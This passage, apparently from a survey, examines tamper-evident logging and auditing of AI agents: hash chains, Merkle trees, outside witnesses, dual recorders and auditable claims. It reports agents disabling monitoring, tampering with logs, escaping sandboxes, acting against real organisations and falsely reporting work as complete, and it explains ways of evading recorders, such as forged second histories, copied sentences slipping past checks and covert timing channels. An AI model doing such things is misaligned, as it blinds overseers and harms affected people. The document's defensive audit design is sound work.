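Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, took on a different problem in the late 1990s: an attacker who takes over the logging machine partway through. If the machine uses one key throughout, the attacker finds it there and can forge the whole log. In their scheme the machine changes the key after every entry and erases the old one. Leaving out the encryption of the entries, it works like this:

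Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, hⱼ)
Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

Aⱼ is the key for entry j, and Zⱼ is a tag stored with the entry. MAC stands for message authentication code, a fingerprint that nobody can compute without the key. A separate trusted machine stores the starting key A₁ and can calculate all the other keys from it.

Suppose the agent takes control of the logging machine after entry 3. It finds A₄, but A₁ to A₃ are gone and it can't run H backwards to recover them, so it can't produce a valid tag for an edited entry 3. It can delete the entry but can't replace it, and the trusted machine will detect the deletion when it next receives the log. The agent can write whatever it wants as entries 4 and 5. If it takes over just before the machine replaces A₃, it can also forge entry 3. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after a takeover.

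In *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, Bellare and Yee (2001) gave formal definitions and security proofs for schemes of this kind and applied them to access logs. "Forward security" means that stealing the current key does not help an attacker forge earlier entries.

This protects an operator against an agent that goes wrong partway through a session, but it doesn't protect outsiders against an operator who also runs the trusted machine, because that operator knows A₁ and can forge any entry. It also isn't always necessary. Schneier and Kelsey designed it for devices that are often offline, such as electronic wallets, and say that a machine with a fast, reliable and permanent connection should simply send each entry to the trusted machine. Many company agents run on servers with such a connection, so it is simpler to copy every entry to a machine the agent can't reach. The copy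 also survives if someone deletes the original.

### Short proofs and split histories

To check an early entry in an ordinary hash chain against a checkpoint of the latest hash, an auditor needs data for every later entry. Crosby and Wallach estimate in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that this could take 800 MB for a log of 80 million events. Their design needs 3 KB because it arranges the hashes in a tree.

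For the first four entries of the agent's log, the tree looks like this:

left = H(H(e₁) ‖ H(e₂))
right = H(H(e₃) ‖ H(e₄))
root = H(left ‖ right)

The root serves as the checkpoint. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor e₃, H(e₄) and *left*. The auditor hashes e₃, combines it with H(e₄) to get *right*, combines that with *left*, and compares the result with the root. The auditor can therefore check one email without reading the firm's other records. Doubling the length of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 80 million entries needs about 27. A similar proof shows that a newer root covers the same early entries as an older one.

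Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when another machine did the signing. They assume the log's keeper is dishonest from the start, so their design depends on outside auditors. If the keeper knows that nobody will check a new entry or checkpoint, it can tamper freely, and the log is no longer tamper-evident by their definition.

Even regular checks can fail if the auditors don't compare what they see. The firm could keep two logs. In the one it gives the client, entry 3 is an email to the employee, and in the one it gives its insurer, entry 3 is the email to the press address. Both logs pass verification, and each reader's checkpoint matches the log that reader receives. The client and the insurer can detect the deception only by comparing checkpoints and finding different hashes for the same log length. If the firm signed both checkpoints,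 they prove that it kept two histories.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, faces the same risk. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), which seals records of agent runs, Certificate Transparency calls for users to exchange the signed roots they receive but leaves the method to later work. *NovaFabric* instead has several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before a reader accepts it. An honest witness that has signed one history will not sign a conflicting one, so a firm would need enough dishonest witnesses to maintain both.

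A public blockchain offers another solution, since every reader can look up the same checkpoint. *Agent Flight Recorder* recommends it for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral third party. For a firm's internal audits, it considers a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. The paper bases these recommendations on analysis and did not test the blockchain against other places to keep checkpoints.

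### The agent logs of 2026

Sharif (2026) proposes a common format for agent logs in *Agent Audit Trail*. Like Dembowski's protocol, the proposal is an Internet-Draft with no official standing. The second version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Its header gives "Standards Track" as the intended status, but the Internet Engineering Task Force, the standards body that hosts such drafts, listed the first version as an individual submission outside its publication streams.

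In this format, each record contains the SHA-256 hash of the previous one. Two programs could write the same record with its fields in different orders and get different hashes, so the draft prescribes one exact form for hashing. Signatures are optional. The closing record of a session includes a hash that covers the whole session, and the draft recommends storing this hash in a separate append-only system. Because this is only a recommendation, a log can comply with the draft even if its operator can rewrite the entire log.

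The closing record is also written only when a session ends, so a session that crashes has none, and the draft suggests that monitoring software add a substitute. Someone who deletes the last few records, including the closing one, can therefore make the session look as if it crashed.

Another field shows whether the recorder wrote the record before or after the action. If an agent's request was refused, the draft requires a record written before execution, because a refusal logged afterwards doesn't show that anything blocked the action. But the chain cannot confirm that this field is true, because it fixes only the order of the records, not when each was written relative to the action. Haber and Stornetta similarly point out that stamping a document some time after it was written proves only that the document existed by the time of the stamp. The draft also allows a time-stamp from an outside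 authority, which an auditor could compare with the delivery time at the firm's mail gateway.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a small open-source package that Brian Kuan wrote for companies that sell agents. The package records each action as a line in a hash-chained file, which a customer can verify without a key or the seller's permission. The seller could still delete a day of embarrassing records and recompute the chain, so Kuan wants an outside witness to store the number of records and the latest hash at regular intervals. He has an interest in calling this necessary because he hopes to fund the project by selling it as a service. But the five-entry example supports the same conclusion, as do designs by people who don't sell such a service. When the article was published, the package's users were mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

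*Agent Flight Recorder* tested the layers of its design separately. The test program tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions, including the last two entries.

| Tampering | Chain | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and outside checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

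The chain missed edits and deletions at only one of the ten positions, the last entry. Each entry in this format stores the hash of the one before it, so no entry stores the hash of the last one. The trees caught these changes because they already contained a hash of every entry. The recorder builds a tree for every 100 events, so 10,000 events fill exactly 100 trees. But in a running log, up to 99 recent entries may not be in a finished tree yet.

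The row on second histories matters more to anyone who distrusts the operator. Someone who edits an entry and recomputes everything after it creates a second valid history. Neither the chain nor the trees detected any of these histories, and only comparison with outside checkpoints did.

### Why a perfect score says little

In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a chained log for AI-assisted work in fields such as auditing and finance. In each trial, a program built a new log and then edited an entry, swapped two entries, deleted one or inserted a forgery. It ran 500 trials of each type of change, and verification caught all 2,000 changes. Nakrani says this result follows from how a hash chain works and that the test only confirms that the software is correct.

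Changing an entry changes its hash unless the tamperer has found a collision, so a checker that recomputes every hash will always find a mismatch if the tamperer has left the other hashes alone. A detection rate below 100 per cent for such edits would point to a bug. Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage and recomputes the whole chain would escape detection every time. Deletions are less certain to be caught, because Nakrani's explanation of why the chain catches them assumes that another entry follows the deleted one.

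The score does not measure how well the chain detects omissions, because none of the trials included one. A chain protects only logged entries, so it would have caught none in a test with 2,000 omissions. Nakrani's design assumes that the software records events honestly, and *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In one test that Zhao cites, a harness's own hash chain flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications.

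Numbering log entries can expose some omissions. In *HANSARD* (2026), a design for logging multi-agent systems, separate recorders number the entries on each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents. Dropping an entry after it has been numbered leaves a gap in the sequence. An action on a channel without a recorder never gets a number, so it leaves no gap.

The time a hash chain adds is no reason to do without one. AuditWeave took about 22 microseconds per event in a log of 10,000 events, compared with 0.24 microseconds for adding the event to a plain list. In a log of 100,000 events, it took 39 microseconds per event, and verifying the whole log took 1.2 seconds. *Agent Flight Recorder* took a median of 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 microseconds for ordinary logging. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the recorder also prepared and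 signed a checkpoint, which it could do in the background. A single step by an AI model usually takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so users would hardly notice the difference.

### When the law requires deletion

Agent logs often contain personal data, and under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, people can ask to have their data erased. But a hash chain is designed to expose deletions. If the firm erases the contents of entry 2 at its client's request, a checker will find the same mismatch as if someone had tampered with the entry.

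Most designs avoid this by storing the content separately and putting only its hash in the chain. The firm can then delete the content, and the chain still verifies. If the firm keeps the content, an auditor can hash it again and confirm that nobody has changed it.

Hashing can also make a log less useful. Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records, so each tool call's parameters appear only as a hash. An auditor with only the log could see that the agent used the email tool but not whom it emailed. To check the approval rule, the auditor would need the separate store, which the operator could lose or withhold. *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges that if the stored content is lost and no other copy exists, the checkpoint proves only that a log existed.

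A hash doesn't always hide the content. If the content is an email address, anyone with a list of the firm's clients can hash every address on it and look for a match. Adding a random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the firm deletes that value along with the content. Sharif writes that the original data cannot be recovered from a hash, which is reasonable for a long document but not for an email address hashed without a random value. The draft also states that hashed records can contain personal data and instructs operators to identify those records.

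Another approach is to encrypt the content and destroy the key when the content is due for deletion. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine. After a set period, the system clears the encrypted content but keeps the row with its hashes and decision, and it adds an entry recording the removal, so the chain stays intact.

*Agent Flight Recorder* derives each event's key from a key that covers a batch of events, so deleting only the event's key achieves nothing, because anyone with the batch key can derive it again. The paper therefore says that the operator must destroy or replace the batch key. But the batch keys come from a single master secret, so the operator would have to deal with that as well. The paper leaves open whether erasing data by destroying keys satisfies the GDPR.

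If the personal data is in the record itself, Sharif's draft replaces the record with a "tombstone" that gives the reason for the deletion. The next record's link doesn't match the tombstone, so the tombstone also stores the original record's hash, and checkers may accept the break. They can still see where the original was in the sequence, but not what it contained. The firm could use a tombstone to remove the details of the unapproved email and give the GDPR as the reason, and the chain would not show whether the GDPR required the deletion.

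Crosby and Wallach offer a partial solution. All parties agree beforehand which entries may be deleted, and labels in the tree let the operator prove that it has removed no others. This suits a rule such as "delete entries after one year". A single client's deletion request is harder, because the proof would need a label identifying the client on each entry, and that label is personal data too.

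## Whether the record is complete and true

The third premise requires a truthful entry for every relevant action. A hash chain can't guarantee this, and usually only the harness writes entries. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone who was not present at a run can check such a record. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct does not prove what it did.

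None of the sixteen agent frameworks examined, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had no append-only audit log, and the other three wrote their own logs. One of those three added a checksum, which it also computed itself.

An AI model read the source code for these verdicts and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the last. Human annotators then judged that last case without seeing the models' scores and agreed with the first model, but no person checked the other fifteen verdicts. On other properties of the same frameworks, two human annotators agreed with the model in 26 of 33 cases, just under the researchers' 80 per cent threshold. So the models may have overlooked something, although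 both would have had to miss it. The audit also covered only frameworks with public source code, and an operator can add a recorder that the framework doesn't include.

Dai and colleagues tested what a hash chain would contribute by adding one to aider, a coding agent, and making aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left a reply from the model out of the record. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, which claimed that the agent had re-run every test and that all had passed. The chain verified on all 28 runs because aider had computed the hashes over the false record.

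### Gaps that nobody intended

SWE-agent, a research harness for coding agents, omitted tool calls from its saved records even when nobody tampered with them. It accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs, GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them, spread across 19 runs, were missing from the records. Nothing in the records showed that calls were missing. Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and two remain unexplained.

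At least 35 of these calls never ran, so losing them matters little to an auditor checking only what happened to the files, but more to one checking what the agent attempted. Suppose the email agent tries to send a client file to a press address, and the harness rejects the call because of a formatting error. The agent then sends a harmless email. If the harness logs only the second call, the firm never learns about the first. Nian and colleagues asked for a record of blocked attempts for this reason.

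The gaps also depended on the model. Dai and colleagues examined 28 SWE-agent records for each model, and the number that would mislead a reader was 4 with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 with DeepSeek V4 and 15 with GPT-5.5. An operator could find the log nearly complete when testing with one model, then get a less complete log after switching to another. Most of the harnesses produced few misleading records, if any. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 were misleading, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

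These gaps arose without any attempt to hide anything, but an agent may also be able to change the record itself. A September 2026 study found that most of the agents it tested could alter traces kept within their reach. Many records are within reach. Aider, for example, keeps its chat history as an ordinary file in the agent's working folder.

### What a careful reader notices

Dai and colleagues tested whether three AI models and a panel of human volunteers could spot doctored records. The records came from fourteen short programming tasks. With each record, the readers also received the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code, neither of which the harness had written.

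The records were useful for understanding a run. The three models correctly named the fault the agent had worked on in 91, 81 and 74 per cent of runs when given the records, but none did so in more than 17 per cent when given only the final code.

The researchers then copied 115 records and removed, added or changed one message in each copy, for example to make a failed test appear to have passed. They revised the alterations until a strong AI model, shown both versions side by side, could not pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. The readers saw only one version at a time.

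| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini flagged 85 per cent of the forged records and Claude 49 per cent, but Gemini also flagged two in five genuine ones. The gap between detection rate and false-alarm rate is about the same for both models. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, and professional investigators might do better. Clumsier forgeries would also be easier to spot.

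Omissions were even harder to detect. Asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 that lacked a reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of the 14 honest ones. Claude did reject all 14 records with the invented paragraph. A reader can notice that an added claim is implausible, but has no such clue when a message is missing.

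The models also overestimated how well the records supported their answers. They had to quote the passages they relied on, and a program checked who had written each passage. The share of answers that the models said were based on more than the agent's own words was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the check showed. A reviewer with this weakness could treat an agent's statement that it finished a job as proof that it did. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents that ran in February 2026, describes several cases in which agents reported a task as complete but the state of the system contradicted the report.

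### A second account of the same run

A harness can write anything in its own log, but it still has to call the model and act on files, programs and the network. Dai and colleagues add a separate logger at the harness's boundary with the model and another at its boundary with the environment. At the model boundary, a proxy logs every request and reply. At the environment boundary, a tracer logs every program that starts and every file that changes. Both send their entries to a ledger outside the harness that uses a hash chain and time-stamps from a public service.

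Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions:

- If the ledger contains a message or tool call that the record lacks, the harness left it out.
- If the record contains one that the ledger lacks, the harness invented or changed it. The researchers call this comparison the reverse check.

In the email example, suppose the model outputs a call that sends a client file to a press address. The proxy logs the call before the harness acts on it, so if the harness omits the call from its own record, the two records won't match. If the harness instead adds a message from the agent saying the employee approved the email, the reverse check finds no such message in the ledger. Neither check requires anyone to judge whether the record sounds plausible.

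The comparison caught all 28 of aider's false records. The strictest test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5, and the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the first run. The two comparisons together detected 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 additions, 16 of 17 changes and 29 of 30 removals. On the 84 unaltered records, the reverse check raised no false alarms. The other comparison flagged 15, all from SWE-agent, which had dropped tool calls in each case.

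The change it missed turned "FAILED" into "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. The harness never sends that output back to the model, so the proxy has no copy. This gap is awkward because the last output often shows whether the work succeeded.

Avoiding false alarms took some tuning. Harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes through the model, such as a note that the run has ended, and the rules have to exempt it. In an earlier test, the comparisons caught 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, they also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. After the researchers read those records and added exemptions, the comparisons flagged only one. A firm that sets up a second writer for its own harness should expect to do similar tuning.

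Exemptions can also hide real changes. When the researchers later added two more harnesses, the comparisons caught 52 of 56 alterations. In one of the four misses, the reverse check detected that "FAILED" had become "PASSED", but an exemption for shortened outputs suppressed the finding.

The researchers also gave an AI model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add false passages that the reverse check would miss. All 65 attempts that used new wording failed, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence to another place succeeded, because the check tested only whether the sentence appeared anywhere in the ledger. An agent that truthfully wrote "all tests pass" early in a run could therefore seem to have written it again after breaking something. A stricter version, which counts each logged passage only once, caught all 50 attempts in the next round but also flagged 2 of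 21 unaltered records from one harness.

### When the harness lies to the model

Checking the record only at the model boundary would not catch every false entry. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues had the harness replace a failing test result with a passing one before the model or the record received it. The proxy logged the false result as a genuine message because the harness did send it to the model, so the record and the proxy's log agreed.

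A tracer at the environment boundary exposed the lie by logging each program's exit code, a number that normally indicates success or failure. The tracer had logged a failure in all 11 runs in which there was a failing result to replace, and the check raised no alarm in 14 honest runs. But the check cannot detect a harness that misreports the text returned by a successful command, because the exit code is the same as in an honest run.

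The method also assumes that the harness cannot write to the ledger or reach the model by another route. In the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers enforced this with separate database permissions and a network whose only exit was the proxy, and no outside connection succeeded.

Finally, the operator has to be honest, since whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it. The model's provider may keep its own copies of the calls, which an auditor can compare with the ledger. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from these runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 72 and 74 per cent of the calls, so an auditor can't always rely on this evidence.

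A second writer adds little overhead. The ledger needs slightly more storage than the record itself, though the way the researchers stored it took nearly three times as much. The proxy delayed each model call by about a millisecond.

The evidence is still limited to five harnesses, fourteen programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, and one operator. The agents in these runs were only doing their assigned tasks. The researchers falsified records, as did an AI model in the last test, but no agent tried to act where neither boundary had a recorder. The study therefore gives good support to the weak reading, on which the operator needs an honest account of what an ordinary agent did. It provides much less evidence about an agent that looks for a way around the recorders.

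### Where to put a recorder

An operator can record an agent's actions in several places. The table applies each of these to the firm's email agent, including when the agent uploads a document with its own script.

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | The task, the model's replies, tool calls, refusals, approvals | Whatever the harness drops or falsifies, and what a script does once it is running |
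| Tool gateway, a server that tool calls must pass through | The tool, the recipient, the attachment, the decision to allow or block | Any action that doesn't use the gateway, such as the script's upload |
| Operating system | Programs, files and connections, including the script's | The purpose of an action, and everything after the agent takes over the system |
| Network edge, where traffic leaves the firm | The destination, time and size of each transfer | Changes to local files, and usually the content of encrypted traffic |
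| Model provider | Every prompt and every reply | Whether a tool call ran, and what a script did |

Recorders close to the model produce entries that are easy to interpret. An entry at a tool gateway can show that the agent emailed a certain file to a certain address, which is the kind of action the approval rule applies to. Recorders further down cover more routes, but their entries are harder to connect to a rule. The operating system may log that a program read a file and sent 40 kilobytes to a server, but not that the file belonged to a client or that nobody had approved the transfer.

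Crude evidence can still be valuable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities, and gives them access to the open internet for some tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation. The transfers did not reveal everything that had happened, but they prompted an investigation, which found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

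The model provider is the only one of these recorders that the operator normally doesn't control, so its copies are useful to a client who distrusts the operator. A firm that runs a model on its own computers has no such outside recorder. An AI company that runs its own agents doesn't have one either, because it is both the operator and the provider, as OpenAI was in the incidents of 2026.

For the email agent, the harness's log works best alongside a recorder that fails in different circumstances. A second log inside the harness would probably miss the same script. Traffic records from the network edge would include the upload, and someone could then ask why the email log has no matching entry.

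### Airlock: a recorder on separate hardware-protected ground

A recorder in the operating system covers the script, but an agent that takes over the operating system also takes over the recorder. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) responds to incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes, and to audits that found some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. It runs the agent and the recorder in separate virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but share the same hardware. The processor isolates them from each other and from the computer that hosts them.

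The agent's machine has no disk or network connection of its own. When the agent tries to open a file or contact a server, the request goes to the recorder's machine, which checks it against the operator's policy, carries it out if permitted, and logs it. This arrangement comes close to Anderson's reference monitor, since every access must go through a component the agent can't tamper with.

When the email agent contacts a mail service over an encrypted web connection, Airlock works through these steps:

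1. The agent's machine asks the recorder's machine to open the connection.
2. The recorder's machine checks the destination against the policy.
3. It writes a log entry and sends it to an append-only ledger that Microsoft hosts elsewhere.
4. The outside ledger returns a signed receipt.
5. Only then does the recorder's machine open the connection.

The entry therefore exists before the action happens, which a hash chain alone can't prove. The wait added about a quarter of a second per connection and 3.8 seconds per task. Overall, the tests took 4 per cent longer with the ledger, on top of the 7 per cent that separating the two machines had already added.

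Airlock doesn't wait for the outside ledger when the agent opens files, looks up server names or makes unencrypted web requests. If an attacker takes over the recorder's machine, the last few seconds of entries for these actions may be lost, but earlier entries are safe in the outside ledger.

A signature on an entry doesn't show which program used the signing key. Airlock adds attestation, a statement signed by the hardware platform that includes a fingerprint of the software the machine started with. The statement comes at the beginning of the log and also names the key. An auditor who knows the genuine recorder's fingerprint can confirm that this software started on the machine that holds the key. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that attestation doesn't prove that nobody has compromised the software since, or that the agent is honest.

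The entries are fairly coarse. Airlock logs the destination of a connection and combines all reads and writes of an open file into one entry. For the unapproved email, its ledger could show that the agent read the client file and then connected to the mail service, but not who received the message. The firm would still need the mail gateway's log to apply its rule. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of permitted services from their guarantees and don't promise a full trace of the agent's computations.

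No commercial processor with the required Arm security features was available when the prototype was built. The prototype was checked in an emulator to confirm that it worked, and its speed was measured on a development board that imitates those features in software. The claim that an agent can't get past the recorder is based on an analysis of the design, so it still needs testing against capable attackers on real hardware.

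### What gets lost between steps

Even if the log contains every action, it may not contain the text the agent could see when it acted. A long task produces more text than a model can usefully handle, so the harness replaces older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. Suppose an employee tells the email agent at the start not to write to anyone outside the firm about a planned merger. Two hundred steps later, the summary omits this instruction, and the agent emails a merger document to a supplier. The log accurately records the email but doesn't show that the harness had removed the instruction.

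In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) call such steps state transfers and argue that the harness should log each one. They cite an experiment in which compaction preserved on average only 17 per cent of the constraints that users had set. Instructions can also be lost when one agent hands a task to another. The second agent receives the task and part of the first agent's context. If that part doesn't include the merger instruction, both agents can have complete action logs that don't show where it was lost.

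An agent may also treat a claim from an untrusted web page as established fact in a later session. This can happen when the agent saves the claim to its long-term memory and a clean-up then drops the note about where the claim came from. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that found this kind of loss in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

The harness may also use the same approval twice if it crashes after a person approves an email, or if it returns to an earlier point and tries again. A log that lists the approval and both emails may not show whether the person approved one email or two. The record needs to include how many times the agent has used each approval.

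For each transfer, Shah and Kathrotia record fingerprints of the input and output text, the text's source and sensitivity, the user's constraints before and after the transfer, and any approvals in force. They tested this on 240 runs, half of which contained deliberate faults of six kinds.

| Record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| A common tracing format | 23.3% | 35.0% |
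| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% |

The researchers chose the faults and designed the records to expose them, so this contrast shows only that the extra fields work for those faults. It doesn't measure how often such faults occur or how well the method would work on live systems. Most of the checks typically take less than a tenth of a millisecond. But to decide whether a reworded summary still contains the merger instruction, the harness has to use another AI model. That model can be wrong, and an attacker may be able to mislead it.

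The harness writes the transfer records, and Shah and Kathrotia assume that nobody has compromised it. A proxy between the harness and the model can keep a second record to check part of what the harness wrote, because the shortened context must pass through the proxy to reach the model. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the ledger showed that two aider records lacked a summary the model had written.

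### Why some paths escape every recorder

More recorders can close many of these gaps, but not all. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) explains why. In its example, a customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. The program could write the data to a file or send it in a message, and the system can control both. It could also hide the data in an output it is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, or use what Lampson called a covert channel, an effect that nobody intended as a means of communication.

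His example was the load on a shared computer. A program sends a 1 by computing heavily for a moment and a 0 by staying idle. Another program on the same machine reads the message by measuring how fast its own work is going. A log of every file, message and connection would contain no entry for this transfer, because only a change in speed passed between the two programs.

This difficulty affects any record, because a record has to count some of the agent's effects as actions and ignore the rest, and an agent can use an ignored effect as a signal. If the operator starts to log processor load, the agent can vary the delay between two permitted web requests instead. Logging the exact time of every request would capture the delays, but an auditor would still need the code to know that they contained a message. Airlock has this problem too. Its designers acknowledge that an agent working with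 the host computer could pass information to that computer through the timing of certain hardware requests.

A covert channel is useful only if the recipient knows how to read it. An email agent acting alone has no such recipient, so it would do better to use an ordinary unlogged route. The risk is greater when an outside attacker controls the agent or when several agents work together.

Lampson's safest solution was to bar the program from communicating with any other program. An agent that has to send emails and search the web can't work under that restriction. If a confined program calls another program, he argued, the other program must be either trustworthy or confined as well. Websites and outside services are usually neither, at least from the operator's point of view.

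Actions on other people's systems therefore leave a large gap in the operator's record, even without any hidden signalling. The firm's network recorder may log that the agent connected to an outside server, but what the agent did there appears only in that server's logs, if anywhere. If the agent started a program there that sends emails a week later, those emails would never pass through the firm's harness, gateway or network.

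METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes July's attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's agents worked on another company's systems for several days and coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents reached well beyond Hugging Face. To reconstruct everything such agents did, an investigator needs records from the operator and every affected site. Some sites may not have kept records, and an intruder with enough access may have changed those that exist.

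## What the records can settle

An auditor with a complete, truthful and unaltered log may still be unable to tell whether the agent broke a rule. The log may lack a field that the rule depends on, or nobody may have decided exactly what the rule covers. The fourth premise, that the records suffice for a verdict, therefore depends on the wording of the claim as well as on the log.

### Fixing the claim first

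The firm with the email agent states that a person approves every external email. That sounds easy to check, but it leaves a lot open, such as which month it refers to and whether approving a batch of emails counts. An auditor who answers these questions after reading the log can pick the answers that produce the preferred verdict. Zhao therefore calls a claim auditable only if it fixes four things beforehand:

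- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

The firm's statement, "Our agent is safe", can't be checked against the logs as worded. Zhao replaces it with the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7. This policy is the approval rule from the earlier example with two details added: one permission may cover several documents for the same recipient, and a permission that the agent obtained on its own behalf doesn't count. The new claim is narrower because it excludes emails without attachments, which might surprise a customer who had read only the firm's public statement.

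The decision rule has three possible verdicts:

- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one action in scope broke the policy. If the breach consists of something missing, such as a permission, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- *Supported*: there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and every one of those actions complied.
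- *Undecidable*: neither of the above. The auditor then names the record that would have settled the matter.

Zhao borrowed this approach from professional auditing. Before auditors accept a job under the international standard ISAE 3000, they ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence. The approach also works for other claims operators make about their agents.

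| Claim | What would settle it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Version numbers of the model, tools and controls in the run's record, compared with those in force | Whether the documentation covers the controls at all |
| "Every external action is logged." | A comparison, in both directions, with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorder |
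| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | A check of the chain against a checkpoint that another party holds, and a comparison with a record the agent doesn't write | Events that no second record covers |
| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches excessive permissions." | Results for each data source, compared with a trivial method | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

No evidence could fully establish the third claim as worded, because a chain makes tampering detectable but doesn't prevent it.

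Zhao illustrates the last claim with a benchmark for spotting agents that have more access than their task needs. A set of rules based on OWASP guidance scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1, where misses and false alarms both lower the score. But flagging every agent scored 0.601, and the rules' score on individual data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. The overall score alone is weak evidence of how well the rules would work at a particular firm.

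### One month of email

Three records bear on the March claim, each written by a different system. The agent's own software writes the agent log. The authorisation server, which issues the permissions, writes the permission log, and the firm's identity team exports it. The mail gateway computes the hash of each attachment itself and writes the delivery log, which the IT department exports. Zhao goes through five invented situations, labelled A to E, to show how the verdict changes with the evidence.

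In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which the operator wrote. The configuration lets the agent email any address, although the task involves only one outside lawyer, and it includes an approval step. The auditor can use it to judge whether the agent has too much access. But it doesn't record any emails, so the auditor can't determine whether the March claim is true.

State B adds the three logs for an email sent on 4 March. The agent logged a permission for the email. The authorisation server logged that an employee had approved this permission at 10:02:11, for the same recipient and the same attachment hash. The gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with the same hash. This email complied, and the finding doesn't depend on trusting the agent's own log. The claim about the whole month remains open until the auditor has matched every other delivery.

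State C is the email to the press address, which the gateway delivered although the server's log contains no permission for it. This contradicts the March claim, provided the log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued a valid permission, which may have begun before March. Zhao recommends that the gateway check for a permission before it delivers an email, which would have stopped this one.

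State D is the undecidable email from the earlier example. A storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour, and the email's entry in the agent log lacks the identifier that links entries across the three logs. Zhao would report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

This is logically right, but it gives a dishonest operator an incentive to lose logs. If the missing hour would have contradicted the claim, losing it improves the verdict to undecidable. Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing but doesn't answer the question. A client could settle it in the contract, for example by treating any undecidable email as a breach unless the firm can show that the loss was outside its control.

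In state E, the signed log verifies but lists three emails, while the gateway lists four. The gateway's entry doesn't establish that the agent sent the fourth email, because people also use the agent's email account. The server has no permission for that email, but the verdict is undecidable until another record identifies the sender. Zhao suggests having the gateway record which program sent each email.

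The server and the gateway are independent of the agent and the team that runs it, but they belong to the same firm. This independence is enough for a manager who wants to check on the agent. A client in a dispute with the firm needs at least one record that the firm can't change.

### Why the agent's own log cannot clear it

The earlier example of two permitted emails and an omitted third was one case of a general proof. Call a decision rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Suppose that an unrecorded violation would leave the records that the rule reads unchanged. Then a sound rule can never return "supported":

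1. Take any possible history of March, and let R be the records that the rule reads.
2. If the agent sent an email without permission in that history, the claim is false, so a sound rule can't return "supported".
3. If every email had permission, consider a second history that is the same except for one extra email, sent without permission and missing from every record the rule reads. The records are again R.
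4. The rule has only R to go on, so it returns the same verdict for both histories.
5. "Supported" would be wrong for the second history, so the rule can't return it for the first one either.

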